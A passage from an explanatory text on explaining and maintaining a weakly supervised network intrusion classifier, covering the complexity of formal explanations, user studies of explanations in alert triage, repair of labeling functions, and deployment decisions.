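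Checking local explanations is harder for an outside auditor than for the operator, who can run the classifier on as many variations of a flow as she likes. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) considers an auditor who receives only a list of decisions and their explanations, and wants to know whether each explanation describes the classifier near its data point. To check an explanation, the auditor needs other points from the list that fall in the same neighborhood. With many features, neighborhoods are usually far too small to contain any. If each neighborhood holds a millionth of the traffic, a list of 10,000 flows contains on average 0.01 other flows in any given neighborhood.

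### What exact answers cost

SHAP and Trustee both give approximate explanations. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves that whether exact local explanations are easier to compute than exact global ones depends on the type of model. For trees and neural networks, the local ones are often harder to compute, even though each concerns a single flow.

Their main concept is the sufficient reason, a set of features whose values fix the answer whatever values the other features take. For an alert from the classifier with the 0.5 threshold, the low port is a sufficient reason, because the output is above 0.5 with either packet size. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that fixes the answer in this way for every input. The port is also a global sufficient reason, because high ports never lead to an alert, whatever the packet size.

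They study five questions, for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs:

- Check: is this set of features sufficient?
- Smallest: is there a sufficient set of at most k features?
- Redundant: can we always drop this feature from a sufficient set? (Globally: for every input?)
- Necessary: does every sufficient set contain this feature? (Globally: for every input?)
- Count: with these features fixed, what share of the possible values for the others keeps the answer?

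| Question | Trees, local | Trees, global | Neural networks, local | Neural networks, global | Linear models, local | Linear models, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | P | P | coNP | coNP | P | coNP |
| Smallest | NP | P | Σ₂ | coNP | P | coNP |
| Redundant | coNP | P | Π₂ | coNP | coNP | coNP |
| Necessary | P | P | P | coNP | P | P |
| Count | P | P | #P | #P | #P | #P |

P means the time grows at most as a polynomial in the size of the problem, so large cases are usually manageable. Every other entry means the question is among the hardest in its class. For NP and coNP, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Σ₂ and Π₂ are believed to be harder, and #P, a class of counting problems, is thought to be harder still. The "trees" are actually a slightly more general kind of diagram, and the neural networks are feed-forward networks, not LSTMs.

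The entries for the smallest sufficient set are surprising. One decision can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient sets, meaning sets that stop being sufficient if we drop any feature, and finding the smallest may require searching through them. Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that a model has only one minimal global sufficient set. An algorithm can therefore find it by starting with all the features and trying to drop each one in turn, in any order.

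For a tree, we can check whether a set of features is sufficient by comparing pairs of leaves. The set isn't sufficient if two leaves give different answers and their paths don't conflict on any feature in the set. For a neural network, each check needs a verifier, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves there is none. With 80 features, that takes roughly 80 verifier runs, each of which may be slow.

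For a linear model, single decisions are easier to explain than the model as a whole. We know exactly how much each feature adds to a flow's score, so we can explain its classification by selecting the features with the largest supporting contributions until the rest cannot reverse it. A global explanation has to hold for every flow, including any whose score is so close to the threshold that a small change reverses the classification. Determining whether such a flow exists is as hard as the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total.

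The proofs also show that each feature is either necessary for at least one input or redundant for all of them. For example, if the classifier uses the port at all, changing the port alone changes the answer for at least one input. But no network may be able to send that input, because the definitions cover every combination of values.

Such strict definitions have a drawback. One odd input is enough to force a feature into the global set, so the set often contains nearly everything. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, analyze a looser version, in which a set S is sufficient if the answer stays the same with probability at least δ. Globally, this is an average over inputs x:

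E[ Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that z matches x on S ) ] ≥ δ

Fixing one more feature never lowers this average, but it can lower the probability for a single flow. Suppose a classifier raises an alert unless a flow comes from a known server and has small packets, and each condition independently holds for half of all flows. The classifier then raises an alert for three quarters of flows. For a flow with large packets from a known server, fixing the server lowers the probability of an alert from 75% to 50%, and fixing the packet size as well raises it to 100%. Dropping features one at a time is therefore unreliable for a single flow.

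For a fixed dataset, a minimal global set can provably be found in polynomial time for any model, while finding a minimal local set remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. The guarantee covers only that dataset. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation fitted to sparse data may miss interactions between features that appear only across a larger part of the input space.

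The tolerance can hide a rare regime, just as an average can. Suppose a classifier flags all flows on low ports, which are half the traffic, and any flow with one particular TTL value, which 1% of flows have regardless of port. The port alone then reaches 0.99 on the measure above. A global explanation with δ = 0.95 would leave out the TTL, even though every alert on a high port depends on it.

### Resolving a disagreement

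When the tree and the attribution for an alert name different features, the operator can find out why in six steps:

1. Make sure that both explain the same output, either the probability or the yes-or-no answer, and treat near-duplicate features as one.
2. Compare the tree with the classifier on this flow and on other flows at the same leaf. If they often differ, set the tree aside.
3. Run SHAP again with new random seeds and with recent benign traffic as the reference set. If the order of the features changes, set the attribution aside until it is stable.
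4. Change the disputed features in the flow, first one at a time and then together, keeping the record possible.
5. Repeat these changes on a random sample of flows from the same leaf.
6. If the flows fall into groups that respond differently, describe each group separately.

Suppose the tree and SHAP both pass the first three steps for the alert that the tree attributes to the port and SHAP to the TTL. The classifier outputs 0.93 for this alert. Changing the port to a high one lowers the output only to 0.91, while changing the TTL to a common value lowers it to 0.20, so SHAP is right about this alert.

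The operator then tests 300 flows from the same leaf. Changing the port cancels 255 of the alerts, and changing the TTL cancels the other 45. So the tree is right about most of the leaf, but about 15% of its alerts (±4 percentage points) depend on the TTL, as hers does. She can collect more flows like these, label them with the classifier and fit a separate tree to them.

Step 4 requires changing the features both one at a time and together. The classifier that flags large packets from low ports and small packets from high ports gives the same answers when port and size change together. An operator who tried only the joint change would conclude that neither feature mattered.

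## Deciding what to do about an alert, a labeling function or a model

Once the operator knows that her alert depends on the TTL field, she still has to decide whether to block the traffic. If the alert turns out to be false, she may want to change a labeling function, and after many false alarms she may want to stop using the classifier. Explanations help with all of these decisions, but each one also depends on evidence that explanations can't supply:

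| Question | Explanation to start from | Evidence that answers it | Likely error without that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this flow an attack? | Attribution for the alert | Packet capture, other logs, the machine's owner | Taking a familiar reason as proof |
| Is a labeling function wrong? | Its votes and their influence on the alert | Checked labels for a sample of flows it votes on | Blaming the rule for the classifier's mistake |
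| Does a repaired function help? | Old and new votes side by side | Changed labels and decisions on all traffic, with a checked sample | Fixing one alert and losing many attacks |
| Will the classifier work on this network? | Extracted tree | A trial on this network with checked labels and test attacks | Trusting a tree because it looks sensible |
| Should the classifier stay in use? | Tree, and attributions for recent mistakes | False alarms and missed attacks, compared with the rules alone | Withdrawing it over a shortcut that only the tree uses |

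### Whether explanations improve decisions

*Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with 18 security practitioners, from analysts to managers. The interviews covered four kinds of explanation: important features, confidence scores, similar past examples and the history of the suspicious object. Between 14 and 16 participants expected each kind to help, while two thought none would meet their needs.

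These were opinions, since nobody classified an alert in the study. One manager knew of nobody who acts on an alert without investigating it first, and an engineer worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack. Participants also didn't always find rules easier to understand than models. Another manager described staff looking for the author of a rule to ask what it meant. An explanation based on labeling functions has the same weakness when someone else wrote them. ARISE similarly relies on the operator's own expertise.

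Later experiments measured decisions. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to audit 20 alerts from a drone network. All had experience with AI or machine learning, though not necessarily with security. The detector was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six. One group saw only the detector's verdicts. Another had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals (changes that would reverse the verdict) and other explanations. The last group could question Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model, which answered using the same explanations.

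| | No explanation | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with the detector | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Kept a correct first answer when the detector was wrong | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy, but someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 0.70. If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, the averages imply that people without explanations accepted about 10.6 of the 14 correct verdicts and 4.2 of the six wrong ones. People with the dashboard accepted 13 correct verdicts and 4.2 wrong ones, and people with the language model accepted 13 and 4.8. The explanations apparently made people more willing to accept correct verdicts but no better at catching errors. Average trust was almost the same for the dashboard (4.20) and the language model (4.23), so the difference in how often people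 abandoned correct answers would not have been visible in these ratings.

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four styles of explanation in a study of 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Participants decided fastest with short rationales written by a GPT model, taking 16.7 seconds with 71% accuracy. With counterfactuals, they took 21.2 seconds and were 78% accurate. Accuracy was 82% with a confidence bar and a rationale that users could open, and 65% with confidence displays alone. The less experienced participants tended to trust the written rationales too much.

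The study was small, with 96 answers per style, used simulated alerts and had no condition without explanations. Rajhans, who works for a security vendor, does not report how often the AI's recommendations were wrong. The higher accuracy could therefore come from better judgment or from following mostly correct advice.

Showing people fewer features can also help. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) gave 13 people intrusion alerts with SHAP explanations that showed either all the features or only those an assistant had selected. Only one participant had used an intrusion detection system before. With the selected features, participants' accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, and their time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. But their trust in the explanations was slightly lower, at 4.95 instead of 5.23.

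Seven of the 11 additional correct answers were on false alarms, which nobody had classified correctly with all the features visible. However, this comparison included only two false alarms. Both conditions also had explanations, so the study tests the choice of features rather than the value of explaining. When participants could switch back to the full list, accuracy returned to 65.4%, but this condition always came last, so fatigue may have contributed.

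Other evidence shows only whether people like an explanation, not whether it helps them handle alerts better. *AnomalyExplainer Explainable AI for LLM-based anomaly detection using BERTViz and Captum* (2025) reports that most participants found a chatbot's explanations helpful and that seven of ten "somewhat" trusted its predictions. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes PAIEL, which gives protocol details and other context to a language model. Analysts judged PAIEL's explanations of network events more accurate and useful than those of a baseline model.

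According to the review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on predictions, even wrong ones. This is a concern for operators who explain alerts with labeling functions or decision trees. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies examine how trust signals affect analysts' decisions, and none of the experiments above used a weakly supervised classifier. A security team can run its own test on past alerts with known outcomes, as long as the test includes enough false alarms to show whether the explanations help people reject them.

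### Acting on one alert

For the original alert about port 123, an attribution can show the operator that the classifier relied on the packet count and the uniform packet size. Both features are consistent with either an amplification attack or a badly configured monitoring tool. The two causes differ in whether the requests came from her own machine or from someone else using its address.

She can look for outgoing requests in the flow records, but if the routers sample one packet in 1,000, they may record none of a few hundred requests. A packet capture at the machine is more reliable. It also shows whether the replies contain the time or long lists of recent clients, which attackers have often requested from time servers because the lists are so large. The machine's process log can show which program sent any requests.

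An empty search result can easily be mistaken for evidence that an alert is harmless. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) examines language-model agents that investigate security alerts, using 1,247 alerts, of which 225 were attacks. The agents often dismissed attacks when they had retrieved no records. For each of the five existing approaches, between 97 and 208 of the 225 attack investigations included at least one empty result. The paper's own system, AIDA, received an empty result in only ten, and it always retrieved some records before reaching a verdict on an attack. People may behave differently, but the operator faces the same problem if a log is missing or she searches the wrong hour.

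The classifier's confidence can also mislead an operator. The classifier learned to predict weak labels, which depend on the accuracies and the share of attacks that the label model assumed, so an output of 0.857 doesn't mean that 86% of such flows are attacks. A manager whom Mink and colleagues interviewed suggested investigating manually whenever confidence is below 70%. For a weakly supervised classifier, an operator should set such a limit only after checking how many alerts at each confidence level were real.

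An analyst may have to act before all the evidence arrives. Limiting the rate of traffic from port 123 for ten minutes is easy to reverse and leaves time to call whoever runs the monitoring tool. Disconnecting a production server does more damage if the alert is false, so it needs stronger evidence.

### Repairing labeling functions with a few checked labels

If an alert is false, the operator can use the trace described earlier to identify the labeling functions that most influenced it. She should check more of the flows on which a function voted "attack" before changing it, because even a good labeling function makes some mistakes.

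*Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) presents RuleCleaner, which suggests repairs automatically. It treats each function as a small tree of tests and works in three stages:

1. Find the smallest set of changes to the functions' outputs on the checked examples that makes those outputs good enough.
2. Add tests to each function until it produces the changed outputs.
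3. Run the repaired functions on all the data and fit the label model again.

The first stage is an optimization problem called a mixed-integer linear program. The solver minimizes the number of changed outputs under these conditions, shown here with the recommended thresholds of about 0.7:

- for each example: correct votes ≥ 0.7 × votes cast
- for each example: votes cast ≥ 0.7 × number of functions
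- for each function: correct votes ≥ 0.7 × votes cast

In the second stage, RuleCleaner chooses tests by Gini impurity, the measure described earlier for growing decision trees. A suitable repair always exists if every pair of examples that need different outputs can be separated by at least one available test. This is nearly always true for text, because two documents usually differ in at least one word. It may not be true for network data, because flows from different classes can have identical records.

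Li and colleagues tested the repairs on text datasets such as product reviews, news and text messages, but not on network traffic, using at most 150 checked examples. The repairs improved the labels on eight of nine datasets, whether the functions came from an automatic generator or a language model. For example, RuleCleaner corrected a language model's rule that marked messages containing words such as "call" as legitimate, although spam often contains them too.

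The gain depended heavily on the label model. Average label accuracy rose from 0.538 to 0.693 with MeTaL, the label model from the multi-task work of Ratner, Hancock and colleagues, but only from 0.685 to 0.690 with a majority vote. Switching from MeTaL to a majority vote without repairing anything would have raised accuracy almost as much. This switch needs no new labels, so it is worth trying first.

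These scores measure the training labels, not how much a classifier trained on them would improve. Also, half of the checked examples in the experiments were chosen from data that the label model had mislabeled. An operator would have to check about 200 flows to find 20 such mistakes if 10% of the labels were wrong.

The recommended thresholds may not suit network rules either. With ten functions, the second condition requires at least seven to vote on every checked flow. Port and size rules usually abstain on most traffic, so RuleCleaner would have to make many of them vote where their tests are irrelevant. A lower threshold for that condition would avoid this.

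Repairs also make rules harder to read. For the text messages, the repaired functions averaged about 14 nodes with 20 checked examples and 25 nodes with 40. The functions grew more slowly than the number of examples, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the repairs do not overfit, or merely memorize the checked examples. Accuracy on checked examples that the repair did not use is a better test.

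### Moving a port threshold

Suppose the flow from port 5555 was a false alarm, because its owner shows that the company's inventory tool sent it. The port rule voted "attack" because the port is at most 6600, while the size rule correctly voted "benign". Only half of the votes on this flow were correct, so RuleCleaner would require a change. Suppose the operator has also checked nine real attacks that the port rule voted on, all from ports below 5000.

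The smallest repair is to stop the port rule from voting "attack" on the one benign flow. The impurity among the ten checked flows is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. Lowering the limit to 5000 or exempting the inventory server would each separate the benign flow from the attacks and reduce the impurity to zero, so these ten flows are no basis for choosing between the two repairs.

The difference appears when she runs both versions on her 40,000 training flows, half of which are attacks. The original rule voted on 12,000 of them and was right on 10,800. She can count the removed votes without any labels, then check a sample of them to estimate how many were correct:

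| | Limit lowered to 5000 | Inventory server exempted |
|---|---|---|
| Votes removed | 2,400 | 150 |
| Wrong votes removed | about 720 | about 150 |
| Correct votes removed | about 1,680 | about 0 |
| Accuracy of the remaining votes | 95% | 91% |

The lower limit looks better on accuracy alone, but it removes more than two correct votes for every wrong one. Attacks from ports 5001 to 6600 that no other rule votes on would lose their only label, and the classifier might no longer learn to detect them.

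The repair can even change the labels of flows on which every vote stays the same. Suppose a flow from port 4000 gets an "attack" vote from the port rule and a "benign" vote from another rule with accuracy 0.92. With the same assumptions as in the earlier calculations, and a label model that estimates the accuracies correctly, the probability of an attack before the repair is:

0.9 × 0.08 / (0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.92) = 0.44

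Lowering the limit raises the port rule's accuracy to 0.95, so the probability becomes:

0.95 × 0.08 / (0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.92) = 0.62

The label changes from "benign" to "attack", although this flow has nothing to do with the inventory tool. A repair meant to remove a false alarm can create new ones this way.

If the classifier doesn't receive addresses, changing the training labels to exempt the inventory server won't help it tell the server's flows from similar attacks. The operator would do better to suppress the server's alerts after classification. She should limit the suppression to the tool's normal schedule and destinations, because an attacker who took over the server would otherwise go unnoticed.

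A researcher interviewed by Mink and colleagues already tested changed rules on historical data to look for new false positives. A weakly supervised classifier needs a longer test:

1. Run the old and new rules on all the training traffic, and check a sample of the changed votes.
2. Fit the label model again and list every flow whose label crosses 0.5, including those on which no vote changed.
3. Retrain the classifier and compare it with the old one on recent traffic. Check samples of the alerts that disappeared and of the new ones.
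4. Retrain once without the repair, to see how many decisions change through randomness in training alone.

Suppose the new classifier cancels 400 alerts, and an analyst checks 50 of them and finds that 20 were real attacks. The repair has probably removed about 160 correct detections. She would reject it or look for a narrower repair, even though it fixed the original false alarm.

### Deploying or withdrawing the classifier

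An extracted tree is a good starting point for deciding whether to deploy a classifier, since Trustee revealed shortcuts in models with nearly perfect scores. But a tree with sensible tests does not show that the classifier will work on another network. To test that, the operator needs to run the classifier on the new network's traffic without letting it block anything, while existing tools handle the real alerts. She should judge this trial with labels that people have checked, because a score against the labeling functions' votes would measure only agreement with those functions.

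Whether people keep using a classifier is likely to depend on how many false alarms it raises. If a network carries a million harmless flows a day, a classifier that flags 0.1% of them raises 1,000 false alarms. Practitioners told Mink and colleagues that they would abandon a tool over false alarms, but they were more tolerant of missed attacks because other tools might catch them. Pekár and colleagues warn that when operators lose trust in a model, they may ignore its correct alerts too. A classifier that raises many false alarms can therefore lead people to stop fewer attacks, even if it detects more.

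Missed attacks are harder to measure. Even if the operator checks 300 random flows classified as benign and finds no attack, just under 1% of such flows could still be attacks. On a network with a million flows a day, that would be almost 10,000 missed attacks. Launching harmless test versions of known attacks with varied timing, packet sizes and ports is more informative, since the Heartbleed case showed that a small change in the attacker's behavior can defeat a classifier.

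She should compare the classifier with its labeling functions on the same traffic. If the labeling functions do as well, she may not need the classifier. If the classifier finds more attacks, she can run both. Ten of the 18 practitioners in the interviews already combined machine learning with rules, and six said machine learning should not be used alone.

Withdrawing a classifier also requires evidence beyond the tree, which can point to the wrong features, as it did for the VPN classifier. The operator should first change the suspicious feature in real flows and check whether the classifier's predictions change. A few dozen reasonable-looking explanations are not enough to justify keeping a classifier either, because so small a sample can easily miss a rare fault.

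If the fault affects only one kind of traffic, she can turn off those alerts and cover the gap with a written rule while she retrains the classifier. The practitioners valued rules for such quick fixes. One manager estimated that even a good rule stays useful for only 30 to 90 days, and a model for perhaps 90 days to six months, before attackers or the network change too much. These estimates come from one person, but they suggest repeating the trial several times a year, with new test attacks each time.
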